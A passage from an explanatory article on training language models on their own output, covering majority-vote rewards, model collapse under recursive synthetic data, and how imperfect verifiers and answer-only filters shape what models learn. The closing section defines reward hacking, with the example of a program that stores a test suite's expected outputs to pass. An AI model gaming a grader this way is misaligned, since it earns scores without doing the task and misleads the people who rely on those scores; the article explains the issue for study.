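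Rejecting too many votes can also limit how much a model improves. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the same model scored 29.5% with the full method, compared with 31.6% with ordinary voting, or 33.5% with ordinary voting and more samples. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model knew too little physics for its answers to agree, and that it sometimes split its votes between different ways of writing the same result. The rule then rejected so many votes that the model had few right answers to learn from.

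Abstaining helps mainly when the vote is close or the samples are unlucky, so a confident error can still be accepted. Catching one requires information from outside the model, such as the tool checks that *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds to the vote.

### How much of the gain is sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues define a sharpened model as one that, on nearly all questions, gives nearly all its probability to the response it scores highest. They often use the model's own probability for a response as the score.

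He and colleagues apply this view to both votes and certainty, arguing that all rewards derived only from a model's own outputs push it towards its initial preferences. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every such method they tested, and when it collapsed depended more on the model's starting abilities than on the method's details. Training on small sets of questions avoided collapse, even when the model's favourite answers to all of them were wrong.

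Tests that allow several tries support the sharpening account. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on votes over the AIME 2024 questions, its one-try accuracy rose from 4.4% to 15.6%, but the share of questions it solved within 16 tries fell from 30% to 20%. On AMC, one-try accuracy rose from 22.4% to 40.7%, while the share solved within eight tries fell from 63.9% to 55.4%. On MATH-500, though, the share solved within four tries rose from 76.2% to 81.2%.

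The narrowing can extend to questions the model never trained on. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on votes among its own answers to AIME 2025 problems, then tested it on AMC. The share of AMC problems it solved in one try rose from 23.2% to 27.3%, but the share it could solve within 16 tries fell from 67.5% to 54.2%.

This account can still hold when a model learns to solve a problem on which its first vote was wrong. The right answer may have been a minority answer from the start, and training on other questions may have made it the most common one. Training has then still corrected the original error, even if the model could already produce the right answer, but the correction depends on the votes on those other questions being more accurate.

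He and colleagues count how many training steps a model can take on its own rewards before its accuracy collapses, and call this number the *model collapse step*. Models that collapse later tend to gain more from reinforcement learning that checks answers against an answer key, so a short run without the key can help developers choose which model to train.

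## What repeated training on unselected output does

When no vote or other rule selects among a model's answers, training on them doesn't favour any of them on average. But each new model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's output, so it can lose some answers by chance. In a synthetic-data loop these losses accumulate, because later models can't learn an answer that no longer appears in their training text.

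### Copying answers from one generation to the next

Shumailov and colleagues analyse the simplest loop of this kind. Each generation of the model gives n answers to a question, and the next generation gives each answer exactly as often as it appeared among those n. The probabilities therefore change only through chance in sampling. Suppose n is 100, and the first model answers 17 × 24 with 398 half the time, with 408 (the right answer) 40% of the time and with 418 the rest of the time. Its 100 answers might include 398 53 times, 408 38 times and 418 nine times. These proportions become the second model's probabilities, and the next round of sampling shifts them again.

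Rare answers disappear first. If an answer has a 1% share, the chance that none of the 100 samples contains it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, its probability becomes zero and it can't come back.

One way to measure diversity is the chance, D, that two answers drawn at random from a model are different. Drawing two answers from the new model amounts to picking two of the n answers it learned from, with repeats allowed. With probability 1/n, both picks land on the same training answer, so they match. Otherwise they are two separate answers from the old model, which differ with probability D. On average, therefore:

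D in the next generation = (1 − 1/n) × D

When n is 100, diversity (D) falls by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations. In the multiplication example, D starts at 58% and would average 29% by then.

Every answer in the latest generation is a copy of one in the generation before. After enough generations, all the answers descend from a single answer given by the first model. Each of that model's answers is equally likely to be this common ancestor, so each number's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share, which is 50% for 398, 40% for 408 and 10% for 418.

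The loop therefore makes an error permanent 60% of the time, which is how often the first model was wrong. Each loop ends at either 0% or 100% accuracy, but the average over many loops stays at 40% throughout. Any one loop may entrench an error, but the process is not biased toward errors.

Total collapse takes many generations when n is large. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the expected number as proportional to n times the entropy of the starting distribution. This proportionality holds for two possible answers. With many, the time levels off at about 2n generations, because by then all the outputs usually trace back to a single original output. The three answers to 17 × 24 would take about 150 generations to shrink to one.

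The correction doesn't affect their main conclusion that total collapse isn't a practical threat because the web holds so much text, perhaps a quadrillion tokens. But for a single question, the relevant n is the number of texts that answer it. For an obscure fact with only 30 such texts, diversity would halve in about 20 generations.

Real models generalise rather than copy frequencies exactly, so they can give an answer that was missing from their sample, and they can also add mistakes of their own. Shumailov and colleagues name two sources of such mistakes besides sampling: a model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit.

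### A model trained on its own Wikipedia text

The experiment that made model collapse widely known used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They repeated this up to a ninth generation and ran the whole experiment five times.

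When later generations trained on none of the original articles, they predicted real Wikipedia text worse than the first model did, though they still learned much of the task. The paper describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues read the plotted curves as levelling off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's perplexity. A rise from 20 to 28, or 40%, fits that range but doesn't match the starting figure of 34. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

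Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first generations of the model wrote about buildings, but the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Repetition was common but didn't cause the damage, since penalising repeated phrases doubled perplexity.

Over the generations, the models produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have produced. The copying loop explains only the first change, because it can lose answers but can't add new ones.

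The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of chance in sampling. The software generated text with a beam search that kept the five most probable continuations at each step, which favours common wording. Drayson and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable token did much more damage than ordinary sampling, so the beam search may have caused some of the loss here.

### Diversity, accuracy and particular errors

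Researchers use "model collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error, an error that grows without limit, the loss of rare content and the appearance of invented content. Losing diversity, losing accuracy and entrenching particular errors are separate effects. In the copying loop, diversity vanishes while average accuracy stays the same. A model can also become less accurate by making many new mistakes without repeating any of them.

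Researchers have disagreed over a single graph because they define collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on its own pictures of faces. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoidable, because the error had stopped rising.

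Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the last, the spread of the curve shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the centre of the curve wanders away. The result therefore combines a loss of diversity, from the shrinking spread, with a loss of accuracy, from the wandering centre.

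### Replacing the old data or keeping it

In Shumailov and colleagues' harsher condition, each generation's output replaced the previous training text. On the web, old pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two arrangements using TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained small models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch, had each one write a new collection of the same size, and either replaced the earlier stories with the new ones or kept both.

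The models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories when synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, but their error stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to it. The growing amount of text could explain part of the difference, so the researchers also tried replacing the old stories with ever larger collections of purely synthetic ones. Performance still declined, but more slowly. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests whether keeping the original text preserves what was in it, regardless of its source.

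The team also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Each round of synthetic data adds random noise. With replacement, the next model is trained only on the newest data, so it carries all the earlier noise plus its own, and the error grows by the same amount each round. With accumulation, the data added in round i make up only 1/i of the pool, so their noise moves the fitted weights only 1/i as far. Because the error is squared, that noise contributes 1/i² as much. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error from noise stays below about 1.64 times what a single round adds with replacement.

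| Round | Error with replacement | Error with growing, purely synthetic data | Error with accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

The same sum applies to the copying loop. If each round adds 100 answers to the pool and the next model learns from the whole pool, the loop loses about 1.6% of its diversity in total, however long it runs. The share of answers that are 398 typically settles within six or seven percentage points of its original 50%. Accumulation therefore keeps the error from taking over by chance, but it doesn't correct the error or recover a rare answer that was missing from the first 100.

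A model can also lose some diversity while its error stays stable. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

### When extra data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, also using linear regression. They assumed that synthetic data follow a slightly different rule from real data, and asked what happens as the total amount of data grows. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error is approximately:

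error = σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, σ² the noise in the data, p the share of examples that are synthetic, and c² the mismatch between the synthetic and real rules. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose there are 100 inputs and both σ² and c² are 1. If 1% of the data are synthetic, the second term is 0.0001. The first term falls to the same size at a million examples, and after that most of the remaining error comes from the synthetic data. If 10% are synthetic, the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples. Even a small synthetic share can stop a model from improving, but its error may already be very low by then.

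The researchers saw such a plateau in small networks that recognised handwritten digits. When they tested GPT-2 on children's stories, adding synthetic stories slowed the improvement from extra text. The researchers expected a plateau to follow, but they observed only the slowdown.

These findings are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error can stop growing over the generations without falling as data increase. The proofs also rest on different assumptions. In the accumulation proof, synthetic data add only random noise, which shrinks when each round contains more examples. In Dohmatob and colleagues' proof, the mismatch stays the same size however many examples there are. Random noise is a reasonable assumption for a good model trained on plenty of data, while a fixed mismatch better describes text from a model with a consistent flaw, such as dropping a ten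 in multiplication. Both proofs measure lost accuracy and don't track any particular wrong answer.

Fresh human text helps less when nobody can tell it from synthetic text. In *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2026) calculated this loss for a training loop that learns answer frequencies and keeps all its data. If a batch of 10,000 new samples contains 100 real ones, the unlabelled batch is only about as useful as one sample known to be real, whereas labels would preserve the value of all 100. The real samples shift the batch's overall frequencies by only 1% of the difference between real and synthetic frequencies, and scaling that shift back up to recover the real frequencies also magnifies the noise.

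A *watermark*, a hidden signal that marks machine-generated content, can recover some of this value. By the paper's formula, a detector with a 10% error rate raises the value of the 100 real samples to about 7.5, and one with a 1% error rate raises it to about 50. A detector helps much only if the share of synthetic text it mistakes for real is about as small as the share of real text in the data.

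### Which features of language fade

If chance alone decided what disappears, the rarest features of language should go first. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, tested this by following 17 features through ten rounds of self-training. Five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters each wrote 3,000 texts per round, then trained on them. In GPT-2, the smallest, some features became much more common and others nearly vanished:

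| Feature | Change in GPT-2 after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" | +126% |
| Regular past tenses | +80% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% |
| Em-dashes | +29% |
| Irregular past tenses | −52% |
| Subjunctives | −53% |
| Passives | −56% |
| Parentheses | −57% |
| Question marks | −92% |
| Exclamation marks | −99% |

Liu proposes that features fade faster when they depend on more layers of grammatical structure. For example, a question usually requires a different word order, while "however" can go almost anywhere in a sentence. Across all five models, structural depth correlated 0.54 with how fast features faded, compared with 0.23 for rarity. The pattern did not appear when Liu trained a model on human text instead.

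Depth is still only a rough guide to which features decline. Exclamation marks need no grammatical structure and almost disappeared, while adverbial clauses, which need a good deal, held steady. The correlation for GPT-2 alone could easily be due to chance. The main experiment excluded the least probable words when generating text, but Liu reports that the link with depth also held under other sampling methods, including choosing words with exactly the probabilities the model assigned.

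GPT-2's sentences had more levels of grammatical structure on average after training, and its vocabulary within short passages became more varied. Anyone who checked only these common measures of complexity would have missed the loss of questions and passives. Liu measured the range of language the models used and didn't test whether what they wrote was true.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares the process with how human languages change. In experiments on *iterated learning*, one person learns an invented language and produces examples for the next person to learn from. The languages become simpler and more regular as they pass along the chain. They stay expressive if people also have to use them to communicate. Otherwise they tend to degenerate, for instance when one word comes to have many meanings.

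Guo and colleagues trained two models with about seven billion parameters each, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, over ten generations of 50,000 passages each. They measured how consistently the models used similar sentence patterns to express similar meanings. For example, "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The nurse handed a cup to the patient" have similar meanings and share a pattern. This consistency rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

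The early rise might have occurred only because training removed irregularities in the original text. To check, the team repeated the experiment, starting with artificial text that was already regular. Consistency still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33, so the decline is much clearer than the early rise. Discarding 30% of the passages at random didn't prevent the decline, but it was prevented by keeping the passages that scored best on tests of how well they conveyed information.

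The models also came to prefer regular verb forms, much as children extend the plural rule to "mouses". But the test used irregular verbs that people inflect in more than one way, so a regular form wasn't necessarily a mistake. Like Liu's experiment, this one is mainly evidence about lost diversity.

### How a particular error can persist

In the copying loop, whether a right or a wrong answer takes over depends on chance. Other loops can preserve a particular error even as new, correct data arrive. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a program that sorts items into two groups. In each round, the previous model supplies a share of the new training labels, and the rest are correct. The program has no information about which labels came from the model, and it uses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels collected so far.

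Suppose the program must learn which whole numbers count as "high", and 50 is one of them. If the first sample contains no 50s, the first model may label 50 as low. When 60% of the new labels come from the model, about 60% of the labels for 50 are then wrong, and the wrong labels are likely to stay in the majority however long training continues. When only 40% come from the model, the correct labels eventually outnumber the wrong ones.

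The same paper shows that if the task is to estimate an average and some of the new data are always real, the estimate keeps approaching the truth even when most of the data are synthetic, though more slowly. A loop can therefore improve on this kind of task even if it remains stuck on another.

A better learning method can also correct the error. Any label that differs from the previous model's answer must be real, so a program that stores its earlier models can give those labels more weight. Amin and colleagues proved that methods exist that recover the correct rule whenever some of the new labels are real, although they ignored how much computation those methods would take.

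Repeated pseudo-labeling can also do harm before the main training begins. When data contain thousands of variables, researchers often screen them, keeping only those most closely related to the labels. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, found that labels from successive models changed which variables seemed relevant in a gene-expression dataset. Later training on real labels couldn't make up for the loss of useful variables discarded during screening. More data makes the ranking of variables more precise, but it can't by itself correct a ranking that the pseudo-labels have reversed.

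### Errors that the sampling software adds

An error can spread faster when the software that generates text introduces the same bias in every generation. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Han, 2026) studies models that start with a row of blanks and fill in several at once. The software chooses those words independently, so if two blanks could hold either "New York" or "Los Angeles", it might produce "New Angeles". The next generation then learns from such combinations, so errors can build up even if each model learns its training data perfectly.

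Han trained two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, for four rounds on their own answers to school mathematics problems. The models filled in four tokens at a time, in random order. One error became more severe in both models. The first end-of-answer marker appeared earlier, even though more text followed it, moving from an average position of 199 to 47 in LLaDA and from 170 to 53 in Dream. In the first round, imperfect learning contributed about as much to this shift as filling in several tokens at once.

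For LLaDA, replacing half the synthetic answers with real ones didn't stop the marker from moving. Han also tested the order developers normally use, in which the software keeps the highest-probability tokens first. The answers then became more alike, and accuracy fell unless Han filtered the answers. The study found that all three outcomes depended on how the software generated the text.

A much simpler mistake, reusing a random seed, can make a model repeat itself within three generations. A *seed* is the starting value software uses to produce random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, gives every request in a batch the same random numbers if the user sets one seed for the batch. Using that seed again in the next generation repeats those numbers.

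To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for each candidate and picks the one with the highest ratio of probability to random number. A token with a probability of 20% should win 20% of the time. But if its random number is 0.05, it wins in about 82% of the requests where it has that probability. Training on the results might raise its probability to 40%, and with the same random number it would then win about 93% of the time.

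The researchers tested whether the damage came from sharing the numbers within a batch or from reusing them between generations. They measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique in the output of StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters:

| Random numbers | Unique sequences at the start | After three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared within the batch and reused | 98% | 15% |
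| Shared within the batch, new each generation | 98% | 96% |
| Separate for each request, but reused | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Separate for each request and new each generation | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Only the combination of sharing and reuse caused the rapid loss of variety. Six other models also lost most of their variety under that combination but kept it when each request had its own numbers. The repetition didn't appear when the researchers made the sampling less random.

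The favoured phrase, which began as a coincidence in the random numbers, also became part of the model. After three generations of shared and reused random numbers, the researchers gave each request its own seed. Most of the variety returned, but the phrase that had appeared in every sample still opened 46% of them.

This could affect how to read other experiments on model collapse. Liu and Han found similar repetition in data released with a published study of Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model. Reused random numbers can't explain Shumailov and colleagues' result, because they generated text with beam search, which doesn't use random numbers to choose words. Even with separate random numbers, three of the eight models Liu and Han examined became incoherent within three generations, although almost all their four-word sequences remained unique.

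## How good a filter has to be

Supporters of filtered self-training attribute model collapse to training on unchecked output. They argue that if a verifier first removes the wrong answers, a model can generate as much of its own training data as it needs and keep improving. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so even a weak model may have a good verifier.

### From STaR to current practice

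*STaR* provided some of the early evidence. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, started with human-written reasoning for ten questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and wrote the rest of the reasoning itself. After training, its accuracy reached 72.5%, compared with 60% for the same model trained to answer without reasoning and 73% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

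Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, left out STaR's hints because they found that hints produced many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning. Their method, ReST-EM, samples many solutions to each problem, keeps the right ones, fine-tunes the original model on them and repeats. They applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models in competition mathematics and programming. Training on the model's own checked solutions worked better than training on human-written ones, and pass@k rose too. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the model overfitted the few thousand training problems.

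Developers now routinely use this step, often called *rejection sampling*. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for physical tasks that answers each question four times. Its developers keep about a million examples that pass a correctness check and other filters, and use them to train a fresh copy of the model before more reinforcement learning. Developers can use the same filter on another model's work. For *Marathoner* (2026), a large model, Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 computer tasks with three sets of tools. Only the runs that passed every test, about 26%, were used to train a smaller model.

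Some filters exclude parts of a run instead of all of it. *GLM-5* (2026) keeps runs that contain mistakes but excludes the wrong parts from the training targets. The model can then learn to recover from a mistake without becoming more likely to make it. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on software bugs, with a second model judging each step. Discarding failed runs improved the share of bugs fixed by 2.4%, while keeping them and excluding only the wrong steps improved it by 3.7%.

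Filtering can determine whether self-training helps. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), the model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.421 on a group of benchmarks after training on its own filtered runs. After training on unfiltered runs, it averaged 0.205, which was worse than before training.

### What an imperfect verifier does to the odds

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 270 of the 300 right ones and 140 of the 700 wrong ones. If the next model gives answers in the same proportions as the accepted ones, it will be right 66% of the time (270 out of 410).

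The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

new odds = old odds × (acceptance rate for right answers / acceptance rate for wrong answers)

Here the verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, in every round. Over three rounds, the odds rise from 0.43 to 1.9, 8.7 and 39, so accuracy rises from 30% to 66%, 90% and 97.5%.

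A verifier that accepted only 9% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones would do just as well, though it would need ten times as many samples. Even a poor verifier can help. If it accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, accuracy rises only to 34% in the first round but reaches 73% after ten. A verifier that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones makes the model worse every round.

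### An error the verifier always accepts

The calculation so far assumes the verifier is equally likely to catch every wrong answer. Real verifiers tend to miss the same errors repeatedly. For 17 × 24, a program that checked only the last digit would reject 406 but always accept 398.

Suppose that one error makes up 5% of the model's answers and the verifier always accepts it. To keep the verifier's averages the same as before, suppose it accepts about 14% of the other wrong answers, which make up 65%. It still accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones overall, and the first round still raises accuracy to 66%. Later rounds go differently:

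| Round | Right answer | Error the verifier misses | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| 1 | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| 3 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 10 | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| 17 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 30 | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Each round, the verifier discards a tenth of the right answers and none of the answers with this error, so the ratio of these wrong answers to right ones grows by a factor of 1/0.9. After about 17 rounds, the error is more common than the right answer. For the first three rounds, accuracy rises so fast that a developer would have little reason to suspect a problem.

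Measuring the verifier's average accuracy only before training wouldn't reveal the problem either. The verifier judges 83% of the original model's answers correctly, the same as in the first example. By round 17 it judges only 45% correctly, because half of the answers now contain the error it can't detect.

A stricter verifier can make the error take over faster. If it accepts only 70% of right answers but still accepts the error, the error becomes as common as the right answers in about five rounds. A verifier that accepted every right answer would prevent the takeover, but the error would still settle at about 14%, nearly three times its original share. STaR and ReST-EM restart from the original model in each round, but this wouldn't help, because the latest model still generates the training examples.

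Developers also use verifiers to supply rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, trains specialist models this way with GRPO. Once the other wrong answers have gone, the right answer receives 0.9 on average and the error the verifier misses receives 1. The average reward lies between the two, so training makes the right answer less probable and the error more probable, and the error eventually replaces the right answer here too.

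A verifier's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether it consistently misses some errors. Here the filter determines which error spreads, and repeated training makes that error common. A single round would raise its rate only from 5% to 12%.

### Conditions for a gain

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved a result based on the same ratio. They considered classifiers that choose between two labels and learn from an unlimited number of filtered examples. The final classifier is always right if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below this limit, and always wrong if it is above:

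limit = 1 / (1 + acceptance rate for wrong labels / acceptance rate for right labels)

If the filter accepts 20% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, the limit is an error rate of 82%. A model that is wrong 70% of the time is under that limit, so one round of training would be enough for perfect accuracy, whereas the odds calculation gives 66%. The results differ because their classifier commits to one label for each input, and it can choose the right one as long as right labels outnumber wrong ones among the accepted examples. A language model that samples its answers also reproduces the wrong ones, in proportion to their share of the accepted examples.

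Their experiments show how much a filter can add when a model often produces a good answer but can't identify it. They trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its single best answer was accurate to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. When it listed 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate in only 19.2%.

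The researchers then trained new models on up to ten million of its answers. Without a filter, the new models were worse than the original, even though they had 50 times as much data. A perfect filter almost doubled accuracy. The new models matched the original when the filter accepted every right answer and roughly half of the wrong ones.

That filter raised the share of right answers from 20% to about 32%, so by the odds calculation it should have produced a clear gain. In practice, the filter had to be that good just to make up for what the new models lost by learning from another model's output. A developer should therefore want a filter that accepts right answers at a much higher rate than wrong ones.

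In a second experiment, the researchers had Meta's Llama-2 summarize news articles and compared ways of choosing which summaries to train on. The newer Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but letting it choose worked about as well as choosing at random. Using the summaries that Llama-2 itself found most predictable worked better, and the model trained on them outperformed the original Llama-2. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 picked examples that were easy to learn from. It also had far more articles to choose from than in its first training, so the gain didn't come from its judgement alone. Still, being better at a task evidently doesn't make a model better at judging another model's attempts at it.

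No filter can help with a question the model never answers correctly, because there are no correct answers to keep. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) studied whether unreliable outside help could solve this problem. In their procedure, the model tries each question several times and a perfect verifier keeps the right answers. An outside source then answers the questions the model failed, and its answers go into training unchecked.

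They proved that the model eventually answers almost every question correctly, provided the source always gets at least some fixed share right. If that share halves, training takes about twice as many rounds. The wrong answers do no lasting damage because the outside answers have a fixed total weight in training. As fewer questions remain, each new answer counts for more, and a right one can outweigh all the earlier wrong ones. But it is demanding to require that the source keep up its success rate as the easy questions drop out.

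They tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The table shows its accuracy on new problems after five rounds, or after one round in the last row:

| Training data | School mathematics | Python programming |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| All of its own answers | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Only its right answers | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Its right answers plus weak outside answers | 44.6% | 32.8% |
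| Human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |

The filter accounts for most of the improvement. The "outside" answers came from the original model, which was given extra tries, and the researchers passed on its correct answers whenever it had any. The experiment therefore shows the value of drawing more samples on hard questions, rather than of new knowledge. When half of the added answers were wrong, accuracy in mathematics was almost as high, at 43.8%. In programming, the extra answers made no clear difference.

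Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, examined how strict a filter should be. In their linear regression, a model learns from n real examples with d inputs, then produces new answers with some random noise. The verifier accepts an answer if it is within a distance δ of the truth. Retraining on every answer leaves the original error, roughly d/n, in place and adds some more from the noise. With a strict filter, enough noise and enough accepted answers, the part of the error that the new model inherits becomes roughly:

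inherited error = d/n × (δ/σ)⁴

where σ is the size of the noise. With 20 inputs and 2,000 examples, d/n is 0.01. If δ is half of σ, the inherited error falls to around a sixteenth of that.

Noise helps because without it, a model would miss by the same amount every time it answered a given question. The filter would then keep only answers to questions the model already answered well, and retraining on them would teach it little. With noise, some answers to the other questions land close to the truth by luck, and the filter keeps them. Too much noise raises the error again. The benefit of some noise supports ReST-EM's random sampling over STaR's choice of one highly probable solution to each problem.

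A stricter filter can make the model worse if training updates only some of the parameters, which many developers do to save computation. Errors in the fixed parameters then distort the rest, and the distortion grows as the filter accepts fewer examples. In the example above, if half of the 20 parameters stay fixed, the best threshold is around 0.07. Sheen and Zhou conclude that the accepted examples must also represent the questions the model will face. Their verifier measures every error exactly, so the analysis doesn't cover errors that a verifier consistently misses.

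### Tests, tools and self-judging

A proof checker is the most reliable verifier, because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Mistakes get through mainly when the formal statement differs from the theorem someone meant to prove. A software test suite is less reliable, because it will accept a bug every time if no test covers it.

Most questions don't come with proofs or tests, but a program can still check part of an answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds such a check to majority-vote labels. A language model turns the calculations in each solution into a short Python program, runs it and compares the result with the solution's final answer. Answers that match get extra votes. In the original ten answers to 17 × 24, 398 beats 408 by five votes to four. If the program confirms 408 and each confirmed answer counts double, 408 wins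 by eight votes to five.

The tool check raised the average accuracy of five small models by 1.5 to 2.9 points compared with ordinary voting. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where one model went from 15.8% to 20.8%. On MATH-500, the same model gained 0.2 points on the easiest problems and 2 points on the hardest. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, but the tool check did better in all 15 comparisons. The method is best at catching calculation errors. If a solution is based on a misreading of the question, a program that repeats its calculations may confirm the wrong answer.

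A model can also judge its own answers. *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judging a text is easier for a model than writing it. Models had to write a sentence using a given set of words, then say whether the sentence used them all correctly.

| Model | Good sentences | Correct judgements |
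|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Large | 27% | 42% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 39% | 54% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 60% | 66% |

This is weak evidence that judging is easier, because guessing on a yes-or-no question is right 50% of the time. The smallest model would have judged 73% of its sentences correctly by always answering no. But a judge with poor average accuracy can still be a useful filter. If the smallest model had accepted all its good sentences and 79% of its bad ones, only 42% of its judgements would have been correct, but filtering would still have raised the ratio of good to bad sentences by a factor of about 1.26.

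When Pang and colleagues used such judgements as rewards, average accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 31.2% to 37.1%. In a separate test without training, models answered again whenever they judged their first answer wrong. Accuracy on one logic task rose from 50.7% to 57.2%, but on a task that required tracking swapped objects it fell from 13.7% to 10.6%. The trained models had at most three billion parameters, so larger ones may judge themselves better.

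Developers often test one model's judgement by comparing it with another's. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), GLM-5.2 checked 4,413 runs and accepted 2,871 for training. GPT-6 Sol made the same overall decision on 91% of a sample of 100, so the choice between these two judges matters little, but an error that both accept counts as agreement. *ClawTrack* (2026) found the closest agreement between judges from the same family of models. They may have agreed because they were right, but related models may also miss the same errors. Having people check a sample of the accepted runs would be a better test.

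### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Most filters check only the final answer, so they can accept a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Sampling more often makes this more likely. If a model has a 5% chance on each try of reaching the right answer through bad reasoning, it has about an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 32 tries.

*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) uses a procedure of this kind. A model reads a source and gives a verdict with its reasons, and the filter keeps any response whose verdict matches the record, whatever its reasons. The first attempts produced a match for 86.2% of the training examples. On the others, one model made 32 further attempts and another made eight, which raised the share to 96.5%. To guard against verdicts that were right by luck, the method then ranks the accepted responses by how well they draw on the source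 and trains on the best one for each example.

A filter can also require evidence that the model did the work. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about weather, accepts a run only if the answer is right and the server has recorded a call to the tool the question requires. This excludes correct guesses made without calling the tool. Runs in which the model repaired an error in its own code can still pass, but the method prioritizes runs with fewer errors and keeps at most two per question, so it probably discards many examples of recovery.

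*ClawTrack* provides some evidence that judging the process helps. It collected about 20,000 runs from leading models and trained smaller models on 5,000 of them, chosen either at random from the runs with correct results or by how well each run had proceeded.

| Average task score | Before training | Random correct runs | Runs with the best process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.285 | 0.326 | 0.410 |
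| Qwen3-30B | 0.439 | 0.479 | 0.637 |

Both groups had the same amount of data and the same training settings, so the difference in their results came from the filter. But the runs came from other models, so this experiment doesn't show how much a process filter would add to self-training.

A filter that checks only the answer is the main reason a model keeps using bad reasoning that happened to produce right answers. According to *EpiCaR*, STaR-style training also often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

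### Exploiting the grader

In *reward hacking*, a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task well. For example, if a test suite runs a program on ten inputs, a program that stores the ten expected outputs will pass.

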